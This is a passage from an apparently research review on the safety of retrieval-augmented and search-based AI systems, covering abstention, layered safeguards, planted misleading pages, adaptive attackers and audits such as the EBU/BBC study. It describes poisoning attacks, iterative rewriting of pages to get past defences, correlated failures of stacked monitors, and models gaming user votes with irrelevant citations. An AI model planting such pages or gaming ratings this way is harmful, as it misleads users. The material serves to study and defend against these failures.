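Developers often train models on such votes, which makes the preferred kinds of response more likely. If an irrelevant citation gets about as much approval as a supporting one and is easier to find, a model can raise its score by adding links without improving its evidence. Users can penalise a bad citation only if they open the page and notice the problem. Miroyan and colleagues stress that their results are correlations, so another feature of the responses might explain part of the preference, but there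 is no sign in the votes that users penalise irrelevant citations.

### Deciding whether the evidence suffices

Before answering, a system can also check whether the retrieved documents contain enough information. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define context as sufficient for a question if and only if there is an answer that is plausible given the information in that context. Context that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient.

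The definition doesn't require A′ to be correct, because a system in use has no known correct answer to compare it with. The 2016 aspirin statement alone would therefore be sufficient context for the woman's question, since it gives a definite answer for her age group. If the search returned both statements without dates, the context would be insufficient.

With one example in its prompt, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly identified whether the context was sufficient in 93% of 115 difficult cases. But when the context was insufficient, models often answered questions wrongly instead of declining. Retrieval also made them decline less often overall. The share of questions declined fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, though many of the additional answers were right.

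More recent models have the same weakness. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave several models on-topic text that did not contain the answer, along with a suggested answer. Nemotron, one of the models, declined to answer in fewer than 1% of cases. When the models committed to an answer, they repeated the suggestion 58.6% of the time if it was worded hesitantly and 81.8% if it was worded confidently.

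The obvious rule would be to decline whenever the context is insufficient. Joren and colleagues rejected it because leading models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Sometimes they knew the answer already, and sometimes the documents supplied a missing piece or clarified the question. The researchers instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence:

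score = σ( b0 + b1 × confidence + b2 × sufficiency )

Sufficiency is 1 or 0, σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1, and the weights b come from questions with known answers. The system declines to answer when the score falls below a threshold. A developer can set a higher threshold for medical questions than for questions where errors matter less.

This raised accuracy on the answered questions by up to 10 percentage points compared with using confidence alone, though the gain depended on the model and the questions. For Gemma, a smaller Google model, the sufficiency label did not improve accuracy on one difficult set of questions. Joren and colleagues also trained models on examples with "I don't know" as the target answer, but these models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined to answer.

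### When more searching makes declining harder

Some questions have no answer that a search could find. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple and Duke University, defines "over-searching" as searches that use resources without making the response more correct. The researchers built a set of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions are about the future, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others contain a false premise, such as how many eggs tigers lay, or leave out an essential detail, such as which Georgia the user means.

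With search, nine models' average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of proper abstentions on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. In discussing these results, Xie and colleagues give the relative changes, 24.0% and 12.8%.

The average overstates the loss for most models. One small model, Hermes3-3B, fell from 60.8% to 27.5%, and excluding it reduces the average drop to 2.5 points. Kimi-K2's abstention score rose slightly. The nine individual abstention scores without search also average 53.6%, not 54.7%.

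To measure the cost, Xie and colleagues introduced Tokens Per Correctness (TPC). The cost of one question is

cost = g + 0.25x + 500s,

where g is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model generates, x the number it reads, including retrieved text, and s the number of searches. The weights reflect typical prices. TPC is the total cost of all questions divided by the number of correct responses, where properly declining an unanswerable question counts as correct.

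Suppose a model writes 200 tokens, reads 2,000 and searches twice for each question. Its weighted total is 200 for writing, 500 for reading and 1,000 for searching, or 1,700. If 60% of its responses are correct, its TPC is 1,700/0.6 ≈ 2,833. A third search that adds 1,000 tokens to read without increasing the share of correct responses raises the total to 2,450 and the TPC to about 4,083. TPC measures efficiency rather than safety, because it counts a harmful wrong answer the same as a needless refusal.

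A single search greatly improved the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini on answerable questions. Accuracy levelled off at about seven searches, while abstention kept getting worse and TPC kept rising. Poor sources also led to more searching. When six models searched a noisy collection of web text instead of current Wikipedia, TPC was 3.6 times as high. Their abstention hardly changed, at 50.1% compared with 50.2%, and was lowest on the live web, at 46.5%.

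Earlier turns in a conversation also affect whether a model declines to answer. In conversations of up to nine turns, GPT-4o-mini became less likely to decline an unanswerable question if the earlier questions had been answerable. After a series of unanswerable questions, its abstention stayed stable or improved slightly.

When every relevant document indicated that a question had no answer, the six models declined to answer 89% to 99% of the time, compared with 16% to 20% when they all seemed to support an answer. The documents may not explain the whole difference, because questions with such documents may be easier to recognise as unanswerable. Documents indicating that there is no answer are also rare, making up only 13% to 22% of those retrieved for unanswerable questions, since people write more often about what they know than about what nobody knows.

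Xie and colleagues tried four remedies. Three changed the instructions to the model, and one added ten artificial documents per question to the collection, each stating that the question could not be answered. These are averages for six models:

| Remedy | Answerable questions correct (%) | Unanswerable questions declined (%) | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 50.2 | 733 |
| Tell the model that it may decline | 69.9 | 60.2 | 555 |
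| Show examples of declining | 69.6 | 63.4 | 584 |
| Have the model first judge whether the question is answerable | 69.9 | 61.5 | 664 |
| Add documents to the collection | 70.9 | 53.8 | 736 |

The prompts raised abstention by 10 to 13 points and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, a good tradeoff wherever errors have serious consequences. The added documents helped less, perhaps because the search ranked them too low for the models to read them.

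Newer models still struggle with harder questions of this kind. *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 889 multi-step questions, each with one impossible step. The best model declined for the right reason 42.9% of the time. Search lowered this rate for nine of the ten models. Depending on the model, it overturned 20.4% to 67.3% of the refusals that were correct without search and corrected 4.2% to 16.9% of the failures. The models ran without extended reasoning and were not told that they could decline, so a deployed system might do better.

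### A search tool that can report failure

Part of the problem is that a search tool returns its best matches even when none of them is any good. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, removed the articles that answered 557 questions from a Wikipedia collection. They then had the tool report that it had found no reliable results. In a stronger version, the tool also suggested another search or the answer "unknown". These are the percentages of questions that the models declined:

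| Model | Ordinary search | Instruction in the system prompt | Tool reports failure | Tool also suggests "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B | 23 | 30 | 97 | 98 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 36 | 57 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 | 1 | 17 | 3 | 6 |

The two strongest models mostly answered from memory. This can be correct, since the rule in *RARE* requires a model to answer if it knows the answer. But after the tool reported failure, Opus 5.5 was right on about 45% of the questions and wrong or evasive on about 47%. At those rates, answering is no better than declining, even if an error does no more harm than a correct answer does good.

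The tool's reports were always correct because the researchers knew which articles they had removed. A real tool has to detect failed searches itself. A simple detector, set to make few false reports, detected only 16% of the unanswerable questions in one set and 37% in the other. A strict language model detected 61% and 71%, but it also wrongly reported failure for 28% and 36% of the questions that were answerable from the collection.

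### What checks miss and what they cost

The most serious objection is that a checker reading the same false page will approve the falsehood. An answer based on the 2016 aspirin statement could have perfect citations and sufficient context and still be out of date. The checker could run its own search with different words and look for newer versions or corrections. This helps when the first search missed good sources, but a falsehood copied across many sites would appear in both searches.

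Checking claims also does little to catch omissions. In the study by Agnoli and colleagues, 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost were for missing content, not errors. An answer that gave the woman only the 12% reduction in the odds of a heart attack would pass every citation check. To catch the omission, a checker would need to know what a good answer should contain, as the doctors who wrote the scoring criteria did.

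Checks also take time. The overviews contained about seven statements on average, and those with citations had an average of 8.5 sources, so comparing every statement with every source would take nearly 60 comparisons. A system can run these in parallel or check each statement only against the page it cites, but it must still either finish checking before it shows the answer or correct the text while the user is reading.

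A system that often declines questions it could have answered will probably lose users, perhaps to a system that makes no checks. Declining can also be harmful. Agnoli and colleagues urge Google to switch off overviews, or refer people to a doctor, when health questions become too complex or risky. But the overviews recommended medical care with appropriate urgency for 94.9% of the emergency questions, and removing them without a referral would remove that advice. A partial answer is often better than a refusal. The system could keep the claims that passed the check and identify the part of the question it could not answer.

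Abstention also lets attackers block correct answers without getting a false one past the checker, if the system treats conflicting documents as insufficient context. For example, a single planted page that recommends starting aspirin could lead a cautious system to withhold the Task Force's advice from the 62-year-old woman.

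## Whether safe parts make a safe system

If no single safeguard is enough, a developer can combine several, but the value of each then depends on the others. For example, a cautious answer checker withholds more correct answers when the filter before it misses more planted pages.

Researchers disagree about how to show that such a combination is safe. Some would secure and test each stage separately, then stack the safeguards. Separate tests need few resources, they show which part needs repair, and most remain valid when a company replaces one component. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a survey, cites experiments that removed one component at a time as evidence that good systems are modular, with complementary parts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates the benefit of stacking by multiplying the safeguards' miss rates, which gives the chance that a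 bad case gets past all of them if they fail independently.

Others hold that only tests of the complete system can show that it is robust. The essay *When Retrieval Makes an Answer Sound Safer Than It Is* makes this argument and notes that the US standards agency NIST advises developers to reassess a model's risks after adding retrieval.

### Safe models reading safe documents

The best evidence for testing the whole system comes from *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), by researchers at Bloomberg, the University of Maryland and Johns Hopkins University. They put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without retrieval. With retrieval, each model received the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia and an instruction to use only those. A second version of the instruction, which also allowed the model's own knowledge, made almost no difference.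 Another model, Llama Guard 2, classified the answers as safe or unsafe.

The researchers also had two models check the paragraphs. In 94.7% of cases, none of the five contained a harmful answer to the question. These are the percentages of unsafe answers:

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
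| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5 | 2.7 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5 | 11.7 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 8.7 | 19.9 | 60.3 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 |

Retrieval made eight of the eleven models markedly less safe. Unsafe documents did the most damage per question, but they were rare. For Llama-3-8B, the overall rate of unsafe answers was

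0.947 × 7.9 + 0.053 × 31.5 = 7.5 + 1.7 = 9.2%,

so about four-fifths of its unsafe answers followed safe documents. A perfect filter would have lowered the rate only to about 7.9%, assuming that the affected questions then behaved like the rest. That is still more than 20 times the rate without retrieval.

An and colleagues tested three explanations. The first, the model's own safety, mattered because models that were safer without retrieval were mostly safer with it. But retrieval also created new weaknesses. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers in 7 of 16 risk categories without documents and in all 16 with them.

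The second was the documents. A single document was enough to change a model's behaviour, and more documents generally made it worse, even though nearly all of them were safe. In a sample of answers that the researchers read, models sometimes used harmless information for harmful purposes. One model used a page about countering climate change denial to write a speech promoting that denial. Models also added harmful details from their own knowledge, even though they were told to use only the documents.

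The third was skill at using documents, which the researchers measured on 445 harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved paragraphs. Gemma-7B refused 22.2% of these, while no other model refused more than 4.7%. Its low rate of unsafe answers with retrieval therefore reflects poor reading more than good judgement. When the researchers replaced the paragraphs with random ones, Phi-3-Medium still answered 28.8% of the questions correctly, evidently from memory, while Llama-3-8B answered only 0.3% correctly. Yet safe documents raised both models' rates of unsafe answers by about 8 percentage points, so a general habit of answering from memory doesn't explain the increase.

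An and colleagues suspect that safety training teaches models to refuse a question asked on its own but not a request to summarise documents about it. Their main comparison can't isolate the effect of the documents, because the instruction changed as well. Newer models have also replaced the ones they tested, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's small increase suggests that the problem is avoidable.

Supporters of separate tests can fairly reply that these models were never shown to be safe under the right conditions. In the earlier notation, the safety test covered M(q), while the system used M(q, D). But testing under the right conditions makes separate testing much harder. A developer would have to test the model with every kind of document the search might return, including harmless ones, which is close to testing the whole system.

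Testing methods built for plain models don't fill this gap. An and colleagues tried two that automatically look for prompts that draw harmful answers from a model. Prompts that worked on a plain model failed once it had retrieval. Adapting the methods to the retrieved documents helped, but changing a prompt can also change which documents the search returns, so the results carried over only partly. A developer who relied on the original methods could wrongly conclude that retrieval had made the model safer.

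### Where answers get lost

Improving one part can also make the whole system worse at ordinary questions. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) followed 500 questions through a simple RAG system in 56 runs and recorded what happened at each step.

The system first lost answers before any search, when it cut 20,958 paragraphs into chunks and discarded very short leftovers. This removed the answers to 23 of the 500 questions with 80-token chunks, and to 3 with 140-token chunks. A retrieval score that only checks whether a chunk comes from the right paragraph would not reveal these losses.

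Muthyam then varied the number of chunks the system retrieved. These are average percentages across the chunk sizes:

| Chunks retrieved | Right paragraph found | Answer text in the model's input | Answer exactly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6 | 69.9 | 45.5 |
| 3 | 77.8 | 74.9 | 48.1 |
| 4 | 80.7 | 77.8 | 40.8 |
| 5 | 83.4 | 79.6 | 36.7 |

Retrieval improved with each added chunk, but the answers got worse after the third. To find out why, Muthyam separated three kinds of failure. In a retrieval failure, the search misses the right paragraph. In a packing failure, the answer text doesn't fit in the model's limited input. In a generation failure, the model has the text and still answers wrongly.

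The difference was largest for chunks of 120 tokens. With five chunks, the search missed the right paragraph for 15.8% of questions, and the answer text was missing from the input for 18.2%. But 80.4% of the answers were not exactly correct, so the model failed on at least

80.4 − 18.2 = 62.2%

of all questions with the answer text in its input. With three chunks, the same calculation gives 27.0%. These figures include answers that were right but worded differently.

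Muthyam suggests that the extra text distracted the model or exceeded its input limit. The limit seems more likely to have caused the sharpest drops. The model, FLAN-T5-base, could read only 512 tokens, and the question came after the retrieved text, so the question may have been cut off when the input was too long. The program that cut the chunks also counted tokens differently from the model. Each part could work as designed and the combination could still fail. Current models accept far longer inputs, so the size of these drops is weak evidence about them. Developers can still apply the same breakdown of errors to any system.

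Performance declined gradually when Muthyam replaced some retrieved chunks with random ones. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 42.1% with 10% of chunks replaced to 33.9% with 30% replaced. However, random text is much easier to ignore than a plausible falsehood.

Scores differed little between repeated runs with 20% of the chunks replaced. Across three runs, the standard deviation of the exact-match score was 0.6 percentage points when the system retrieved two small chunks and 1.4 when it retrieved five large ones. Only the random replacements changed between runs, because the model always chose the most probable next word. Scores would probably vary more for a system that searches the live web.

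### Why ranking scores miss distracting pages

Developers usually judge a search component by scores that researchers designed for human readers. A common one is normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which gives less credit to a relevant document the further down the list it appears. If only one document is relevant and it has rank i, the score is

nDCG = 1 / log2(i + 1),

or 1 for first place and 0.39 for fifth. This suits people, who start at the top and often stop early. They can also skip a useless result, so an irrelevant document simply earns nothing.

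A language model receives all the retrieved documents at once, and an irrelevant one can mislead it. *The Power of Noise* (2024) found that accuracy fell by up to 25% when a related document that lacked the answer was added to the one that contained it. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025; EACL 2026) tested six models with one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones. Depending on the model, accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower with strongly distracting passages than with weakly distracting ones, although both sets would receive the same standard retrieval scores.

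Their alternative builds on *The Distracting Effect* (2025), which measures how distracting an irrelevant passage is by the probability that a model answers from it instead of declining. Trappolini and colleagues give each passage p a utility for question q:

u(q, p) = R × ( 1 − P(model declines | q, p) ).

R is 1 if the passage contains the answer and −1 if it doesn't. The score for k passages, called UDCG, averages the positive utilities u⁺ and the negative ones u⁻ separately:

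UDCG = σ( (1/k) Σ u⁺ + (γ/k) Σ u⁻ ).

The function σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1, and γ, set to 1/3, is the weight of the distracting passages.

Suppose that a search on whether the 62-year-old woman should start aspirin returns the Task Force's 2022 statement first, followed by four pages that don't answer her question. The model would answer from the statement alone 90% of the time, so its utility is 0.9. If the other pages are about the history of aspirin and the model would answer from each of them only 10% of the time, the score is

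σ( 0.9/5 − (1/3) × 0.4/5 ) = σ(0.153) = 0.54.

If they are articles for heart-attack survivors, and the model would answer from each of them 90% of the time, it is

σ( 0.9/5 − (1/3) × 3.6/5 ) = σ(−0.06) = 0.49.

The nDCG is 1 in both cases.

Across six models and five sets of questions, nDCG had an average correlation of 0.54 with the accuracy of the final answers, and UDCG had 0.64. That is an 18% improvement, although Trappolini and colleagues report up to 36%. The share of relevant passages, which ignores rank, reached 0.58, so about a third of the gain comes from ignoring rank. A version of UDCG that learned a weight for each position did hardly any better than the simple one.

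The choice of irrelevant passages also affects how often a system gives wrong answers. Trappolini and colleagues selected the best five of 25 passages, first by relevance and then by utility. Choosing by utility cut wrong answers from 9.5% to 3.0% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 18.2% to 10.9% for Gemma-3-4B, mainly because the models declined to answer more often. A deployed system couldn't select passages this way because the relevance labels depend on knowing the right answer.

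UDCG is a compromise between the two sides. It scores passages one at a time, but uses the model that will read them, since a passage that distracts one model may not distract another. It can't capture what happens when passages reinforce or contradict each other. Its correlation of 0.64 is higher than the standard scores achieve, but not high enough to replace testing the final answers.

### What three safeguards are worth together

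Suppose that a developer stacks a site filter, a model trained to weigh sources and an answer checker, and that each misses 20% of bad cases. If their misses are independent, all three miss

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008,

or 8 of every 1,000 bad cases. If they all miss the same cases, 200 get through and the second and third safeguards add nothing.

Results in between are likely because some cases are harder than others. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 are hard, and that each safeguard misses 90% of these and 12.2% of the other 900. Each still misses 200 cases overall. Even if the misses are independent within each group, the number that gets past all three is

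100 × 0.9³ + 900 × 0.122³ = 72.9 + 1.6 ≈ 75,

about nine times as many as the simple multiplication predicts. The 2016 aspirin statement, which could get past all three safeguards, is a hard case of this kind.

False alarms can also add up. If three safeguards each block 10% of good cases independently, together they block 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. If they all block the same good cases, the total stays at 10%.

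For two safeguards with miss rates p1 and p2, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula:

P(both miss) = p1p2 + ρ √( p1(1 − p1) p2(1 − p2) ),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Stacking by multiplication assumes that ρ is zero.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how far this holds for safeguards that review an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before they take effect. One safeguard used fixed rules that match patterns in the text of an action. The others were language models acting as judges. On 560 actions that a safeguard should have blocked, the results for two of the pairs were:

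| Pair | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a model | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two models | 1.1% | 5.2% |

For the two models, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.43. Rules and models overlapped much less, although this advantage shrank on an outside set of cases that the rules suited poorly. Yang also found that a safeguard's individual score is a poor guide to what it adds. Extra rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that a group of three models had missed.

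This matters for search because many proposed safeguards use language models to judge queries, filter pages or check answers, and their misses may overlap in the same way. A record that one document replaces another works differently and might catch cases that all the models miss. But Yang tested agent actions, not retrieved documents. The closest evidence for retrieval comes from *TriShieldRAG*, where planted documents that had passed one defence did slightly better against the remaining defences than against none.

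Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on models without retrieval. Based on tests of each safeguard alone, the full stack should have refused 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%. It also let through more harmful requests than those tests implied, wherever there were enough data to tell. Much of the overlap in what the safeguards missed came from differences in how easily the model complied with each request when it had no safeguards. That supports the hard-case calculation, in which safeguards fail together without sharing a mechanism.

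Improvements in quality don't reliably add up either. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) combined three techniques whose separate gains implied a 46.6% increase in a retrieval score. The actual increase was 17.2%. However, gains in faithfulness (how well answers stuck to the retrieved text) were nearly additive.

### Testing every combination

The most direct test is to run all combinations of safeguards on the same cases. In *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization*, Chong (2026) did this for answer quality, testing all 16 combinations of four optional features of a RAG system on 24 questions with each of two models. The system scored 4.31 out of 5 when its only added feature was a step that checked answers for completeness and searched again for missing points, compared with 4.11 when it used the other three features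 together.

The design can also show when components overlap. The completeness check added 0.51 points when the system did not use documents' tables of contents to find sections, but only 0.27 when it did. Chong treats this difference as only suggestive, because it was the only one of eleven interactions that stood out and it shrank when other models scored the answers.

For safety, five safeguards, one from each view, would give 2⁵ = 32 systems. Let f0 be the failure rate with no safeguards, fA and fB the rates with one safeguard each, and fAB the rate with both. If each safeguard removes the same share of failures whether or not the other is present, then

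fAB = fA × fB / f0.

If f0 = 50%, fA = 20% and fB = 25%, the predicted rate is 10%. A measured rate of 18% would mean that the safeguards largely catch the same cases, while a rate of 4% would mean that they work better together than their separate results predict.

The cases should include false pages, hidden instructions, outdated official advice and harmful requests. They should also include harmless questions and surprising but true claims, to penalise systems that refuse or distrust everything. The researchers would need to record what each stage did, as Muthyam did, and repeat the runs with several models.

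With 1,000 bad cases, a true failure rate of 0.8% would produce about eight failures, enough to distinguish it from 7.5% but not from 1.5%. Running 32 systems three times on these cases takes 96,000 answers per model, not counting the harmless questions. Levy and colleagues recorded about 358,000 query evaluations for roughly $5,200 in cloud computing, so 96,000 is manageable for a simple RAG system. Search agents that read dozens of pages per question would cost far more.

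If the results for single safeguards predicted the other 26 combinations on new cases and new models, developers could safely test safeguards one at a time. If the predictions failed only for certain pairs, such as two checkers built on language models, developers would have to test those pairs together but could test the rest separately.

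## Whether test results hold against adaptive attackers and in use

Even a test of every combination of safeguards would use bad pages prepared in advance, whereas a real attacker can study the finished system and rewrite a page until the attack succeeds. Researchers therefore disagree about whether a lower attack success rate is evidence that a system is robust, or only that it withstands the attacks that were tested.

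One reason to think test results will hold is that much bad text, such as the Task Force's 2016 aspirin statement, isn't aimed at any defence, so nobody will rewrite it to get past one. Attackers who don't know which defence a company uses may also behave much like those in a published test.

But attackers can learn a lot by trial and error. They can publish a page, put the question to the product and change the page if the answer is still correct. If each version has an independent chance p of working, the chance that at least one of n versions works is

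1 − (1 − p)^n.

In tests by Dong and colleagues, planted pages misled GPT-5 in 5.0% of cases when it chose its own searches. If every attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 versions of a page would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The true figure could be far lower, because GPT-5 may fail nearly every time on a few questions and never on the rest. The researchers used one planted page per question, so they could not tell whether the failures were concentrated in this way.

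### Gaps between attacks and defences

In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 135 papers from May 2020 to April 2026, of which 64 are mainly about attacks, 56 about defences and 15 about evaluation. They found three mismatches between published attacks and the defences and tests meant to address them.

Attack papers often differ from defence and evaluation papers in what the attacker knows in advance. Some attackers know the exact question, such as whether a healthy woman of 62 should start taking aspirin. Others want to influence every future answer on a subject, for example to have their product recommended whenever someone asks about heart attacks. Of the 64 attack papers, 31 focus on attacks on unknown future questions or on extracting documents that the attacker cannot name beforehand. Only 2 of the 56 defence papers and 1 of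 the 15 evaluation papers do.

The gap is even wider for false answers. Of the 31 attack papers, 25 try to change or block answers to questions the attacker doesn't know in advance, but no defence or evaluation paper has this as its main setting. The other six attack papers, both of those defence papers and the evaluation paper deal with leaks of private documents. However, the labels describe only what the researchers tested. RobustRAG limits the influence of a planted page whatever question the attacker had in mind, so it may offer protection that nobody has measured.

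The stage mismatch concerns where attacks begin and where defences act:

| Stage | Attack papers | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|
| Documents before retrieval | 42 | 4 |
| Searching and ranking | 5 | 12 |
| Use of retrieved documents | 1 | 21 |
| Extracting or protecting private documents | 16 | 19 |

Only two of the four defences in the first row control or record where documents come from. The other two trace bad answers back to documents already in the corpus. Later safeguards can still stop a planted page, so the figures don't mean that most attacks meet no defence. The shortage of research on checking documents as they enter a corpus matters most to the corpus owner, who could make those checks.

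Many defences look for odd text, but recent false documents read normally and fit in with the rest of the corpus. Xu and colleagues recommend looking instead at a document's origin, its behaviour across many questions and its influence on the answer. For example, a page retrieved for hundreds of unrelated questions would stand out even if its wording were ordinary.

A language model helped screen papers for the survey, reducing 8,262 titles and abstracts to 636 and later judging 552 of 617 full papers eligible. Experts then chose 132 of these and added three more. The survey's counts therefore leave out over three-quarters of the eligible papers, and a different selection could change the counts considerably. Xu and colleagues say the counts show broad patterns and are not exact measurements.

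Mu and colleagues also found that research concentrates on attacks. Data poisoning made up 28.4% of the literature they classified, more than any other subject, while general defence frameworks made up 14.9%. The two reviews probably share many papers, so their agreement is only weak confirmation.

### What an adaptive test requires

Researchers often test a new defence against attacks that others designed for undefended systems, which can overstate how well the defence works. Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time without the defence and 10% of the time with it. If an attacker can rewrite the attack to succeed 60% of the time despite the defence, the defence lowers the success rate by 30 percentage points, rather than the 80 measured in the first test.

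Xu and colleagues propose that an adaptive test give the attacker all non-secret details of the defence. The attacker would know how a filter works, for example, but not a password. The tester also has to set a budget, such as the number of pages the attacker can plant, and let the attacker revise the attack after seeing the results. The tester should report accuracy without an attack as well.

Few researchers have tested safeguards against attacks designed to defeat them. Xu and colleagues name RobustRAG and RAGShield as notable exceptions. RAGShield compares numerical claims across sources and over time in systems that use government documents. RobustRAG's certificate covers every attack within its limits, including adaptive ones. Shen and colleagues also tested ReliabilityRAG against a page they had written to evade its contradiction check. The shortage of such tests is serious because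 security researchers have repeatedly broken published machine-learning defences by designing attacks specifically for them.

A defence can also pass an adaptive test because the attacker wasn't good enough. Researchers who attack their own defence have little reason to keep trying once it has held up for a while, so a test by a separate team would give stronger evidence.

### Simulated pages, fixed collections and live audits

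The common kinds of test differ in what they can measure:

| Kind of test | Does the system retrieve the bad page? | Does the page change the answer? | Can others repeat the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated pages among real search results | Unknown, because the researchers insert the page | Yes or no, by comparison with a run without the page | Only with saved search results |
| Fixed collection of documents | Known, but only for that collection | Yes or no, by the same comparison | Yes |
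| Audit of a live product | Usually unknown | Usually unknown, because only the final answer is visible | Not exactly, because the product and the web change |

Dong et al. and Chen et al. used simulated pages, which lets researchers attribute a changed answer to one page but does not show how hard it would be to get that page into the search results. GPT-4.1-mini's 90.5% failure rate in SafeSearch applies to pages that had already reached the model. If only one planted page in 100 got that far, the overall failure rate would be about 0.9%.

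With a fixed collection, researchers can give every system the same documents and know which ones are false. According to Xu and colleagues, one such benchmark, RAGuard-Bench, uses real misinformation from the web rather than artificial documents. But a fixed collection goes out of date, and newer models may have seen its questions in training. Developers can also tune a system to a known set of attacks without making it safer against others.

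An audit covers the whole product, including the ranking rules and filters that companies don't disclose. Its main weakness is that the auditor rarely knows why an answer was wrong. If a chatbot gives the outdated 2016 advice on aspirin, it may have found the old statement, misread the new one or answered without searching.

Many researchers use a language model to judge the answers, which adds errors of its own. If t is the true failure rate, m the share of failures the judge misses and f the share of good answers it wrongly marks as failures, the measured rate is

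t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f.

If a judge misses 3% of real failures and wrongly flags 3% of sound answers, a true failure rate of 50% is still measured as 50%, but 5% is measured as 7.7% and 0% as 3%. Judging errors therefore matter most when comparing the safest systems. In SafeSearch, the judge recorded bad outcomes in only 0.81% of answers produced without a planted page, so false alarms were rare in those cases. They may have been more common when a model described a planted claim in order to reject it.

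Changing search results can also raise or lower a product's score when its safeguards have not changed. Researchers for the British think tank IPPR collected more than 2,500 links from four AI products in October and November 2025. They warned that the cited sources "can change overnight", according to Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*. Researchers can save the pages to compare several models on the same results, but the saved pages gradually go out of date, as other fixed collections do.

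### The EBU and BBC study

In an early audit, *Evaluating Robustness of Generative Search Engine on Adversarial Factoid Questions*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) reported that subtly manipulated questions led products such as Bing Chat, PerplexityAI and YouChat to give wrong answers. They also reported that models with retrieval were more likely to make factual errors than models without it. These findings are now mainly of historical interest because the products and their models have changed.

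The largest of the later audits covered here is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 news questions in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and any opinions the assistant had added.

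They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, followed by inaccuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing, while the other three assistants averaged about 34%. The four assistants hardly differed in accuracy, with significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of their answers.

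Some of the errors came from old information. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing an article from 2006. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Pope Francis as the current pope in at least one answer, although he had died in April. Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death. Gemini presented a joke from a satirical Radio France programme as serious evidence. None of these errors involved an attack, and most reputation filters would accept the BBC and Radio France as sources.

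The sourcing figures may not reflect ordinary use, because each question came with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few users would add. The raters also worked for broadcasters, which have an interest in how these products present their work. But many of the factual errors are easy to verify, and given the spread across countries, one strict newsroom is unlikely to have produced the overall result.

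The BBC had done a smaller study in December 2024, so it could compare its own results. The share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% (of 362 answers) to 37% (of 237), a larger drop than chance would easily explain. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance. The first study used paid versions of three of the four products and the second used free ones, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

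### Later audits

The EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to Advanced Television's *Study* (2025). Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, has since begun its own repeated test. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes the aim as a public benchmark that others can audit, and its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports the first results.

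TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report, describes how Full Fact put the same 22 questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The chatbots were mostly right and resisted well-established falsehoods, but their answers changed from day to day. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.

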